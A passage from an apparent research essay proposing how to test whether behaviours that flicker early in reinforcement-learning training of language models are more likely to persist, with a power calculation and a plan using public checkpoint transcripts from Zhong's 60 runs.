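Early checkpoints do allow some predictions, but these extend a steady trend, whereas predictions from flickering would have to rely on interruptions in one. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) found that the main direction of change in the weights develops almost linearly during reinforcement learning. Researchers used this to speed up training by up to 2.5 times while keeping more than 96% of the final reasoning ability. They did not find the same regularity in ordinary supervised fine-tuning or in distillation, where one model learns from another's outputs.

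A proper test would record many behaviours during the first half of many training runs and check which are present at the end. It would have to include behaviours that never became stable, since looking back from known shifts hides the false alarms. It would also need a comparison group of behaviours that appeared at a steady low rate because, by the Price equation, a behaviour with an average rate of 10% can spread faster than an absent one even if it never flickers. The test could then show whether a behaviour that averages 10% by alternating between long stays near 0% and near 50% is more likely to last than one that is always at 10%.

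Flickering would also add little as a warning if it predicted no better than simpler signs. In the experiment with internal features, a feature's correlation with reward at the start already indicated which way it would generally move, and researchers can measure that correlation at a single checkpoint.

The test would need a lot of data. If 10% of steadily rare behaviours become stable and 20% of flickering ones do, it would need about 200 independent behaviours in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. Behaviours from the same run are not independent, since one change in the model may affect them all.

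Zhong's experiment would be an easy place to start because the transcripts are public. Each of the 60 runs has a checkpoint every 50 steps, and every checkpoint answered the same 62 held-out prompts. Researchers could use the first six checkpoints to identify personas that appeared and vanished, then count how many were back at step 600. With only 12 checkpoints per run, they would miss most brief appearances, and with 60 runs they could detect only a large effect.
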